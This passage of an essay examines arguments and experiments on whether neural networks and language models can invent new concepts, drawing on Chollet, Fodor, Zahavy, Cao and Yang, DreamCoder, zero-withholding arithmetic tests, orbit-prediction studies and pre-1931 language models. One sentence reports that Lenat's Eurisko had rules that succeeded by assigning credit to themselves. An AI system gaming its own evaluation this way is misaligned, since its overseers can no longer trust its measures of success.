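The networks that learned clock arithmetic and ABA patterns formed abstractions during training, but people already had those abstractions. Some critics think that networks can never form one that people don't already have, and that we can know this from how networks work, without more experiments. Critics often forget to check whether such an argument would also apply to people. People have invented concepts, so an argument that implies they can't must contain a mistake.

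### Can a network only fill the gaps between its examples?

Chollet published the best-known argument in 2017, in the Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning*. He was writing about abstraction and reasoning in general. Applied to new concepts, his argument runs like this:

1. A trained network is a chain of smooth transformations that turn one set of numbers into another.
2. Training fits this chain to examples, so the results are reliable only where the examples are dense.
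3. The network can therefore only interpolate, or fill the gaps between its examples.
4. A new concept has to work in situations that are unlike any of the examples.
5. So a network can't produce one.

Chollet gave the example that a network would need thousands or even millions of launches to learn how to get a rocket to the moon, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few.

Interpolation means estimating values at points that lie between the examples. On a line, if the examples are 3 and 9, then 5 lies between them and 12 doesn't. If each example is a pair of numbers, the examples can be plotted as pins in a board, and the points between them are those inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. Mathematicians call this region the convex hull, and it has an equivalent in any number of dimensions.

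But an image consists of thousands of numbers, and with so many dimensions hardly any new point lies inside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if the number of examples is more than about

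2^(d/2) ÷ d

For 20 dimensions this comes to about 50 examples, and for 100 dimensions to about 11 trillion. The number grows so quickly because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. If the peel of an orange takes up the outer 5 per cent of its radius, it makes up 14 per cent of the volume of an ordinary orange but over 99 per cent of a 100-dimensional one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes from the same geometry that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation. Its authors were surprised to find no existing definition of interpolation or extrapolation in the machine learning literature.

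Balestriero and colleagues also studied real images, each summarised by a trained network as 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, over 90 per cent of new images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share fell to between 0 and 14 per cent, depending on the image collection. Networks still classify new images well, so if extrapolation means working outside that hull, they do it constantly and successfully.

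Chollet defines interpolation differently. In a later edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, the textbook his post came from, he says that networks interpolate on a "manifold", a curved surface on which the data lie. On a clock face, 3 lies between 2 and 4 along the rim, but not on the straight line that joins them. Going from 2 and 4 to 3 is therefore extrapolation under the rubber-band definition but interpolation under Chollet's.

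His definition is reasonable, but it makes the argument much weaker. The network that learned clock arithmetic started with 113 symbols and nothing to show which ones were next to each other. Training had to arrange them in circles before any symbol could be "between" two others. If a new concept is a new way of arranging things, gap-filling happens after the concept exists, and the argument doesn't cover how the concept forms.

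Predictions outside the sampled region can sometimes work too. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for certain smooth functions of very many variables, a method can learn in one region and remain stable in a larger one, though its accuracy may improve more slowly. But nobody has shown that the functions involved in mathematics or warehouse-keeping are of this kind.

### What reasoning in steps changes

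Chollet's argument also assumes that the network answers in one go. His textbook gives the example of adding two four-digit numbers, such as 4,357 and 8,936. There are 81 million such pairs, and he says a network trained on a sample of these sums never quite learns the exact method.

But a single column of the sum has only 200 possible cases: two digits, with or without a carry. A network can train on all 200, so no column will be new to it. If it writes down each digit and carry and uses them as input for the next column, it can add numbers of any length, as long as it makes no mistakes. Choosing which digit to write is also an all-or-nothing step, so the whole process is no longer a smooth transformation. Real models do make mistakes, as they did when Barman and colleagues gave them 35-digit sums, but that is a problem of reliability, not a limit on what the method can express.

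In 2017 Chollet said that programming and long-term planning were out of reach for deep learning "no matter how much data you throw at them". He wrote that even with millions of product descriptions paired with their source code, nobody could train a network to produce the code from the description. This claim no longer holds. In a test that let GPT-6 Astra write programs while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize saw it write board parsers, search algorithms, planners and even small software libraries for a single game.

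Chollet could say that he meant a network that writes the whole program in a single pass, whereas an agent runs its code and repairs it. That distinction is fair, but his post gave readers no reason to expect it to make so much difference.

Chollet has since changed his view. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, he wrote that it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison 2024). He explains in his textbook why this impressed him. Between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up language models about 50,000-fold, but models without step-by-step reasoning improved only from 0 to around 10 per cent on the test. By searching through possible chains of reasoning, o3 reached 76 per cent at about $200 per puzzle and 88 per cent at over $20,000. Chollet saw "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", though he thought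 that so much computing made the result less impressive.

Fluid intelligence may not be necessary for such a score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a network with only 75 million weights, trained from scratch on puzzles of this kind, solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. This fits Chollet's original argument, which would predict good results on puzzles close to the training puzzles and poor results on those further away. According to Summify's summary of an interview with him, Chollet attributes the success of coding agents to rewards that software can verify, such as unit tests, and not necessarily to greater fluid intelligence.

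The textbook doesn't fit well with the claim that AI can't create abstractions. Chollet thinks networks do "a decent job" of acquiring abstractions during training, but that ordinary ones can't recombine them on the spot. Most critics who appeal to the upper limit say the reverse, that models recombine existing ideas well but create no new ones. Chollet also thinks that everything we meet is a recombination of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning", so for him "it only recombines" wouldn't be much of a criticism.

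### Can anyone learn a concept they don't already have?

Fodor's argument, from *The Language of Thought* (1975), is about learners of every kind, and he had people in mind.

1. To learn a concept, a learner guesses what it applies to and checks the guess against examples.
2. The learner can make only those guesses that its present concepts can express.
3. A correct guess about what a concept applies to already expresses that concept.
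4. So nobody can learn a concept that they couldn't express beforehand.

Suppose a girl hears that 7 plus a blip is 7, and guesses that a blip is the number that leaves any other number unchanged when you add it. If she can make that guess, she already has the idea of zero and has learned only a new word for it.

Fodor accepted that, on this view, a huge number of concepts must be innate, and his critics asked whether "carburettor" was one of them. The view also implies that Brahmagupta and every Babylonian scribe before him were born with everything they needed to express zero. If having the means to express a concept is enough for people, it should be enough for machines. A big enough network can represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs, as Marcus pointed out, so in this very generous sense it has the means to express arithmetic with zero even before training.

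The weakest premise is that all learning consists of making guesses and checking them. Carey's bootstrapping, in which words serve as placeholders before they have a meaning, is one attempt to describe a different way of learning. Training a network also works differently, because the clock network came to treat hours as angles without having to guess that they are. Fodor would have said this isn't learning, and that a blow on the head might also leave someone with a new concept. But if a machine ends up with a concept it didn't have before, it hardly matters whether we call the process learning.

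### What a system can express and what it can find

Fodor's argument is partly right. In a sense, new concepts often just make it easier to find things that could already be expressed. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) builds this into its definitions. It measures the length of the shortest solution that a system can find within a fixed search budget, and treats the length as infinite if the system finds none.

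A warehouse robot might have eight basic instructions, such as "forward", "left" and "grip", and need a particular sequence of ten for one job. The robot can express that sequence from the start, but there are 8¹⁰ sequences of ten instructions, just over a billion. If it has time to try a million, it will almost certainly fail to find the right one.

Now suppose the sequence contains "stop, raise, grip, lower" twice, and the robot has a single instruction, "take", that does all four. The job becomes "forward, take, left, take". With nine instructions there are 9⁴ = 6,561 sequences of that length, so the robot can try them all. Without "take", it could have expressed the solution but couldn't have found it in practice.

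Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, offers a different picture of how a learner might outgrow its concepts. Say each of its experiences consists of two numbers, but its concepts capture only the first. From the experiences (3, 4) and (1, 2), it misses the 4 and the 2. The learner tries to keep this total low:

sum of the squares of what it misses + λ × number of dimensions in its concepts

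Here λ is the penalty for each added dimension. A concept for the second number would reduce the error by 4² + 2² = 20, so it is worth adding if λ is less than 20. Amornbunchornvej proves that a new dimension unrelated to what the learner is missing always adds more penalty than it removes error. Fodor could reply that the second number was in the learner's experience all along. But every clerk who looked at an empty shelf also had the relevant information, and having that information falls far short of having the concept of zero.

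In this model, imagination can also lead the learner to add a concept. If λ is 10 and the learner misses a 2, the saving is 4, which is too small to justify adding one. If it imagines the same experience twice more, the saving becomes 12 and it adds the concept. That seems wrong as a rule for learning about the world, because imagining something again isn't further evidence for it.

Cao and Yang cite a more recent mathematical result, by Avestimehr and colleagues, that resembles Fodor's argument. It concerns systems that retrain without outside help. If retraining never expands the range of outputs that such a system could produce at the start, the system can't discover anything outside that range. However, a language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, however tiny, so its range includes every text that anyone could write.

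The main obstacle is the low probability of finding the right sequence of steps. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, and the model has a one in a thousand chance of getting each one right. It would need around 10³⁰ attempts to get all ten right together. If it were rewarded for each correct step along the way, it would need only about 10,000. Whether such a discovery is feasible therefore depends heavily on whether the system gets any sign of partial progress.

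### Does a language model lack the jump from experience to theory?

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, bases his argument on a discovery that he thinks came with almost no such signs. He works at Google DeepMind, where he was part of the project that built the theorem-proving system AlphaProof. He starts from a distinction that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew between three kinds of inference, which a warehouse ledger can illustrate:

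- Deduction: empty shelves get blank lines, and shelf 12 is empty, so line 12 will be blank.
- Induction: on page after page, the empty shelves have blank lines, so empty shelves get blank lines.
- Abduction: line 12 is blank, which would make sense if shelf 12 was empty, so perhaps it was.

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Abduction can also come up with an entirely new rule, for example that the clerk never bothers to count the top shelves. Zahavy's argument is then:

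1. A theory like general relativity starts from assumptions that follow neither from the data nor from earlier theories.
2. Induction finds patterns in data and deduction draws out consequences, so only abduction can reach these assumptions.
3. In physics, abduction depends on imagining physical situations and intervening in them, which language models can't do because they have no experience of the physical world.
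4. So a language model can't invent a theory like general relativity.

When Einstein began working on gravity, Newton's theory fit almost every observation. In that theory, one kind of mass measures how hard an object is to push, and another measures how strongly gravity pulls it. Experiments had shown that the two are equal to about one part in a billion, and this equality is why all objects fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet, Vulcan.

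In 1907, Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof wouldn't feel any gravity. A physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, meanwhile, would see dropped objects hit the floor together, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration were locally the same, which is the jump Zahavy has in mind.

It took Einstein another eight years to find the equations. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close by 1913, but rejected the right approach because they mistakenly thought it contradicted Newton's law where gravity is weak. Zahavy thinks a modern language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly do this part of the work and even find the mistake.

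Zahavy mainly argues against the idea, which he associates with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is data compression. On this view, a good theory is a short program that reproduces the observations, and discovery consists of finding shorter ones. Zahavy objects that Newton's theory had almost no errors left to remove, so nothing would have pushed a compressing system towards curved space and time. It would more likely have kept Newton's theory and assumed an extra planet to account for the remaining errors.

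Compression can do more than this argument allows, because it also favors theories with fewer parts. Newton's theory has two kinds of mass, inertial and gravitational, that happen to match to nine digits in every material anyone has tested. A theory that treats them as the same thing is shorter, even if it predicts nothing new. Zahavy considers a similar objection and replies that general relativity looked simple only afterwards, and that Einstein first had to get through years of complicated failures. That is a good reply if the system accepts a change only when it shortens the theory at once. But a search can keep a clumsy draft for a while in case it leads to a better one, as Einstein did.

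There was also a small error signal in Mercury's orbit. Einstein showed on 18 November 1915 that his new theory gave the right orbit, a week before he presented the final equations.

The claim that models lack abduction has held up less well. Zahavy grants that ARC puzzles already test abduction, because they give too few examples for statistics and no instructions from which to deduce the answer. Leading models now do very well on these puzzles and on the games that followed them. His remaining argument is that ARC has no physical side, whereas Einstein relied on imagining what his body would feel.

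But the thought experiment doesn't seem to depend on having a body. Newton's laws imply that dropped objects in the accelerating box reach the floor together, so a system that is good at deduction can work this out without feeling anything. The hard part was deciding that the resemblance to gravity mattered. Almost everyone has felt their stomach drop, but hardly anyone has developed a theory of gravity from the feeling. Zahavy himself adds that other strong convictions can play the same role, such as Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the Sun must be central, and that belief wasn't a bodily sensation.

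As a remedy, he proposes giving AI systems a simulated world in which to experiment. He thinks video generators show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in the videos they trained on. Google DeepMind's Genie goes further by generating scenes that respond to actions. A future version that followed consistent physics might let an AI cut the cable of an imaginary lift and see what happens. Such a simulation would be a good source of ideas, but it couldn't confirm them. For example, if its physics came from everyday videos, it wouldn't show how starlight bends near the Sun.

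Genie is also a trained network, so Zahavy is arguing against learning from text alone, not against deep learning. He also limits the remedy to the physical sciences. In mathematics, he says, a model would explore formal systems, and a language model connected to a proof checker can already do that.

### Missing words and missing tests

Cao and Yang make a broader argument, which doesn't depend on physics or the body.

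1. Open-ended discovery needs new primitives, meaning basic concepts or operations from which people build solutions. New arrangements of old ones aren't enough.
2. It also needs a way to judge which new primitives are worth keeping, and no existing test may be able to register their value.
3. Current systems rely on a vocabulary and on tests that people supply.
4. So current systems can't make open-ended discoveries, and making them bigger won't necessarily help.

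They call the first shortage the vocabulary gap and the second the verifier gap. They judge whether a new primitive is useful by minimum description length, a principle that prefers the shortest total description, including the definitions. The robot's "take" instruction is an example, and this table counts the instructions in three jobs.

| What the robot has to store | Without "take" | With "take" |
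|---|---|---|
| forward, take, left, take | 10 | 4 |
| right, take, forward, take, forward | 11 | 5 |
| take, left, take, take | 13 | 4 |
| Definition of "take" (its name and four instructions) | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 34 | 18 |

Each use of "take" saves three instructions and the definition costs five, so the new word pays for itself the second time the robot uses it. A word that the robot used only once would make the total longer. In general, a new primitive is worth having if

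length of its definition + length of all solutions with it < length of all solutions without it

Cao and Yang also require that a new primitive bring some previously unreachable task within the search budget, as "take" did. The two conditions overlap as written. An unsolved task counts as infinitely long, so a primitive that makes the last unsolved task solvable satisfies the first condition no matter how long its definition is. The first condition would work better if it applied only to tasks the system could already do.

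### Programs that add to their own vocabulary

Machines have been doing a limited version of this for some time. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues developed, starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, and searches for short programs that solve the tasks. It then looks for pieces that recur in its solutions and adds a piece to its library if that shortens the total, as with "take". It also trains a neural network to predict which pieces a new task will need, to guide the next search. The process then repeats with the larger library. In one case, DreamCoder built a function for finding the nth largest number in a list from simpler functions it had already added, and used it to sort lists.

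A more recent system, Stitch, concentrates on the middle step and extracts reusable pieces from large collections of programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) applies the compression principle to ARC puzzles without a neural network. Its program, AlexNot, searches for the programs that best compress each puzzle's examples. AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at the very low cost of $0.000035 each, but the best language models score far higher. People supplied the pattern-matchers that guide its search.

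So machines can add primitives to their own vocabulary. Cao and Yang acknowledge DreamCoder but point out that people chose its tasks, its programming language and its test of success. "Take" is also only an abbreviation, since it does nothing that the original eight instructions couldn't. Negative numbers seem different, because 3 − 5 had no answer before people had them. A system that only shortens solutions it has already found seems unlikely to propose an answer to a calculation that its rules don't allow. But the distinction isn't sharp, because mathematicians later showed how to define negative numbers using pairs of ordinary ones, so in a rich enough language they are abbreviations too.

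Language models also make up vocabulary when it helps with a task, as GPT-6 Astra did with its shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Cao and Yang would say this isn't enough, because an abstraction has to outlast the context in which the model invented it. That is a good objection for a model on its own, but an agent can save its shorthand in its notes.

They also claim that no current system could see pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people and arrive at the idea of number without having trained on mathematics. They offer no evidence for this, but experiments that withhold a concept from training can help answer the question.

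### Who could have marked zero out of ten?

The verifier gap is milder for something like a new drug, which may take years to test, but everyone knows what would count as success. The gap is more serious for a concept like entropy. Much of its value lay in theories and technologies that didn't exist yet, so no test available when it was introduced could have measured all of that value.

AI has advanced fastest, and produced many of its most striking results, where answers are easy to check and clearly right or wrong. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, three computer scientists react to claims by OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve certain problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The three are helping to organise an independent review, which may be hard work but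 can settle whether a proof is valid in a way that no review could settle whether a new definition will still be useful in fifty years.

But this is just as true of people. Nobody in 628 could have tested zero on the mathematics of later centuries. Cao and Yang say human scientists cope with this because many of them follow their curiosity in different directions, and some ideas that seemed useless turn out to matter. They suggest a large population of AI agents might do something similar.

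A system can also test a concept provisionally by measuring how much it compresses what the system already knows or how well it predicts new observations. Two older programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat show what can go wrong. Eurisko, from the early 1980s, could revise its own rules for judging what was worth pursuing, and some of its rules succeeded by assigning credit to themselves. Its predecessor, AM, seemed to produce many mathematical concepts, but Lenat later concluded that this was largely because random changes to programs in its language often happened to correspond to something mathematical. A more reliable check is to delete the new concept and see whether the system gets worse at anything. Researchers used the same check to establish that the clock network relied on its clock.

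### What the arguments rule out

Chollet's argument works against a bare network that has finished training and answers in a single pass, because that network can only apply what training has already built. The argument doesn't show that training can't build something new, and it is much weaker when the network can write down intermediate steps and use them. Cao and Yang's point about memory also applies to a bare network.

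Neither of these objections rules out a whole system with a loop, a library and some way of checking its ideas. Zahavy's argument would at most rule out the invention of physics concepts by systems that have learned only from text, and even then he hasn't shown that a physicist's bodily imagination is necessary. The verifier gap is a real difficulty for whole systems and should make them slow to recognise their best ideas, as it has made people slow to recognise theirs.

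Fodor's argument proves too much. If it showed that networks couldn't acquire new concepts, it would also show that people never had. It would then be as hard to explain how Brahmagupta acquired the concept of zero as to explain how a machine could.

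## What happens when a concept is kept out of the training data?

If no argument from first principles shows that a network can't come up with zero, the next step is to train one without it and see whether it does. Nobody outside the company that makes a chatbot can show what its training data left out, so Ruthenis could explain away almost any success. Withholding a known concept avoids that problem because the experimenters know what the network wasn't shown.

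The drawback is that experimenters have to train a model from scratch on restricted data. All the models they have built this way are much weaker than the leading commercial ones.

### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 sums with two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They saved for the test any problem with a zero in the question, like 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, or an answer of exactly zero, like 3 − 3 = 0. Problems like 5 + 5 = 10 stayed in the training set. The networks wrote one digit at a time, so they had to write 10 as a 1 and then a 0, and zeros made up 2.5 per cent of the symbols they learned to write.

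One network had 800,000 weights and the others had 124 million, the same size as the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Carey and Spelke have argued that language helps children reach new concepts of number, so Zeng and colleagues trained one of the larger networks on English first. They took about eight million web documents, turned most of the digits into words ("100%" became "one hundred percent") and threw out documents that still contained symbols like + or =. This left 45 per cent of the documents. They trained another network on unfiltered text for comparison.

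Although the networks learned to do sums without zero, none could do sums that included it. Their accuracy on the zero problems did not improve over 50,000 training steps.

They could learn zero from examples, though. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained a zero, the network that had trained on filtered English got over 60 per cent of the test problems right. With 1,024 such problems, it got over 90 per cent. On average, training on English cut the number of examples needed by 48.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 41.2 to 55.9). But training ran for 25,000 steps of 64 problems, so the network saw each of the 10,000 problems about 160 times.

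It isn't clear why English helped. Zeng and colleagues wonder whether the network drew on the meaning of words like "nothing". Alternatively, training on any richly structured data might make the weights better suited to learning patterns. Researchers could test this by removing "nothing", "none" and similar words from the English and seeing whether the advantage shrinks.

### A missing concept or an unexplained sign?

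A network's failure on this test doesn't show that it lacks the concept of zero or can't create it, because models that saw zero many times in training also fail to connect it with a new sign. The network trained on unfiltered text failed, and that text must have been full of zeros. Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1B, two open models with a billion weights each, had seen ordinary arithmetic in training. They also failed when Zeng and colleagues gave them new symbols for all ten digits and withheld the new zero in the same way.

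The training procedure suggests a simpler explanation. Zeng and colleagues corrected the networks only on their answers, and a 0 appeared only at the end of an answer. A network therefore had to process a 0 only after writing one, when the correct next step was always to stop. It learned when to write a 0 but had no chance to learn how a 0 affects a sum.

The networks may even have represented zero without having a symbol for it. By a rough calculation, a few hundred of the training problems would have been like 3 − 3 + 5 = 5, where the running total passes through zero but no zero appears. A network that worked from left to right would have to represent that total. The networks might have used another method, though, and finding out would require examining their internals, as Nanda and colleagues did with the clock network.

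Zeng and colleagues also withheld each of the other digits in turn. For one run, they worked out which digit the network seemed to substitute when the missing digit appeared in a question.

| Missing digit | Most common substitute | Share of errors it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 41% |
| 1 | 3 | 59% |
| 2 | 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 6 | 80% |
| 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 9 | 6 | 53% |

Every digit in the table except 5, which is already in the middle, came out closer to the middle than it should have. A guess near the middle is reasonable for a learner who knows only that a sign stands for some digit. It will sometimes be exactly right for a digit like 5 but hardly ever for 0 or 9, which were the hardest digits for the networks. In base 8, the hardest were 0 and 7. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the networks can interpolate but not extrapolate, since digits in the middle have more neighbours for a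 network to draw on.

A person might do better if she could study the training problems. Given ten thousand sums in an unfamiliar script, where one sign appears only at the end of longer answers, she might notice that this sign comes just before the sign for one in the last column, as in 10, 11, 12, and infer that it's worth one less. But she could compare examples and test guesses, whereas each network had to start its answer at once, without its training problems in front of it. Zeng and colleagues didn't test networks that reason step by step. They didn't test people either, but any adult, like Llama, would already have the concept of zero and would only have to match it to a new sign.

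Training also did not reward the networks for developing a concept of zero, because they could solve every training problem without it. Their weights no longer changed once the test began. Brahmagupta, by contrast, worked among people who calculated for a living and would often have had to subtract a number from itself.

The failure persisted as the networks grew from 800,000 weights to a billion, which gives some support to the moderate version of the upper limit. However, a billion weights is small for 2026, and none of these networks could write out its reasoning as the models that succeeded at the ARC-AGI-3 games do. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training on a narrow set of sums doesn't teach a network to calculate with a sign it has only ever written at the end of an answer, but it is weak evidence about whether a much more capable system that can write out its reasoning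 could arrive at the concept of zero.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Researchers can also use a physics simulation to withhold a theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. They generated the orbits with Newton's laws but gave the network only coordinates and the time between them, so force never appeared in its data. The network predicted positions in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

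Kepler could also predict orbits well, by treating them as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small sample of true forces and had it predict the others. A network that already represented something like force should need only a few examples, but the predictions were poor. They then repeated this across thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. From five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law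 every time.

The network may have failed to recover Newton's law because it couldn't have known the forces. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, for the same reason that all objects fall at the same rate, so the strength of the force on it can't be worked out from its positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit, which should leave mainly the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body noticeably moves the other, but that network didn't recover Newton's law either.

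Work on the board game Othello suggests why a network might predict orbits without learning the concept of force. Networks that could predict legal moves were trained to reconstruct the board. They often misplaced pieces, but in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They had apparently learned only as much about the board as their original task required. Similarly, a network can predict an orbit just by continuing the ellipse.

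In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the task so that force would be more useful. Vafa's network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which were close together, and it never fully learned how they were arranged in space. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead. They also added noise during training so that the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use.

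With 100 positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. With only two, it encoded the force instead, with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions don't trace out much of an ellipse, but they are enough to find the next one if the network can work out the pull of the star:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

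Suppose a planet moves from 10 to 12 along one axis. Without any pull, it would coast to 14. If it reaches 13.5 instead, the pull accounts for the missing 0.5, and a network given only the first two positions must be able to calculate that 0.5.

This shows that a network can learn to represent force without receiving it as data. But Liu and colleagues gave it a large hint by choosing two positions, because they knew that Newton's laws need no more. They also found the force because they knew what to look for. Their simulation was also easier than Vafa's, because every planet orbited the same star. The network with 100 positions made better predictions, so training for accurate prediction alone would not have led a network from Kepler's laws to Newton's. Zahavy made a similar argument about Einstein, who replaced a theory that had almost no errors left to correct.

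### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a much more ambitious experiment proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He would give an AI system all knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Several groups have trained language models entirely or mainly on old text, though none of these models seems to have reached a major later discovery unaided. One of the largest is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

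Digital computers didn't exist then, so Levine and colleagues tested whether models like this could learn to program from a few examples in their context. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model changed a plus to a minus to write the function that shifts the letters back. Larger models did slowly but steadily better. This is some evidence that a model can extend what it learned to a kind of text it has never encountered, but it isn't evidence of invention, because the examples supplied the idea of a program.

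Levine and colleagues also suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, like Igor Sikorsky's helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computing machines, but they report no such results. Any failure would be hard to interpret, because the models are still weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on easy multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

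| Model | Latest text | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of the gap comes from questions about things that happened after talkie's training data ends. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions from their own tests, the difference between talkie and an otherwise identical model with modern training data fell by about half. But talkie also does badly on questions about its own period. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, its conversational version scored 22.6, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Because talkie has learned so little of the science of 1930, its results are little evidence about whether deep learning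 could have produced the science of 1936.

The main obstacle is a shortage of text. Luo and colleagues trained their model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens, less than half a per cent as many as Llama 3. Levine and colleagues think they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Text quality is also a problem, because computers have to transcribe scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from raw computer transcriptions as from human ones. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

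### How the future leaks in

Even a small leak of later knowledge can ruin a test of discovery. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronisms, but talkie can still give details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. They also used modern AI in the last stages of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well talkie followed instructions, and talkie trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. This would make a surprising discovery harder to trust, although it doesn't mean that Claude taught talkie any physics.

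Luo and colleagues took more care, removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their scanned books. When they taught TypewriterLM to answer questions, they also accepted only answers made of words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Claude wrote the first thousand questions to go with these answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. TypewriterLM's base model then learned to write the rest.

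A test of the cutoff measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models with historical cutoffs assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff, while the probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, changed little across the period. This suggests that there was little leakage in general, but an average over many events could easily miss a few stray pages about the specific discovery being studied.

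GPT-1900 shows how much those few pages can matter. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about experiments that contradicted nineteenth-century physics, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the spectrum of light from hot objects (*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*). However, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version, reports that the standard base model's data include some text from after 1900. The model behind the physics experiments was also trained on physics texts from up to 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that hot objects emit energy in fixed amounts, so those texts could contain part of the answer.

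The model also had a good deal of help, because someone who knew how physics turned out had picked the experiments that mattered from all the puzzles a physicist in 1900 might have worked on. Explaining why the old physics fails is also easier than proposing a replacement.

Hassabis's test has a similar problem with its 1911 cutoff. Einstein published his idea about gravity and acceleration, the jump that Zahavy thinks a language model couldn't make, in 1907, so a complete library from before 1911 would contain it. A model that passed the test would have done something extraordinary, but it would refute Zahavy only if the cutoff were moved to before 1907.

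### Tests for the strongest models

Because the leading models have trained on nearly everything published, testing them requires unpublished material. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) claim in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* to show that language models can't go beyond their training data, but they tested this on only one electrical circuit, for which a model had to write programs that generated artificial measurements. A physicist would probably also struggle to simulate the noise in a circuit she had never measured, and this task has little to do with forming concepts.

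A better approach is to invent a world with its own physical laws. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing whether AI systems can find simple theories of such worlds. It also notes that people may not be able to find the next great theory of physics either, because it might be too complicated or impossible to test. If AI systems could discover the laws of invented worlds, or rediscover old theories withheld from them, but found no great new theory of real physics, part of the difficulty might lie in physics rather than in AI.

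Most laws a designer is likely to think of would be variations on real ones. For example, if gravity in the invented world weakened with the cube of distance, a model could get the answer by adjusting Newton's formula, without any new concept. A stricter test would use a law that is hard to state, or even to notice, without a concept the designer had invented for the test. The concept would then be new to people as well as to the model. The designer would have to keep it unpublished until the test was over and show that some people could find it.

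## Have AI systems introduced new concepts in mathematics and science?

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth wrote on LessWrong that language models "have never done anything important". He said they hadn't proved a theorem anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science, despite having memorised more than any person could.

Abram Demski, who also works on agent foundations, asked other readers for counterexamples. He offered one himself, a second-hand story about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist assumed the idea was online somewhere, but couldn't find it even when he knew what to look for.

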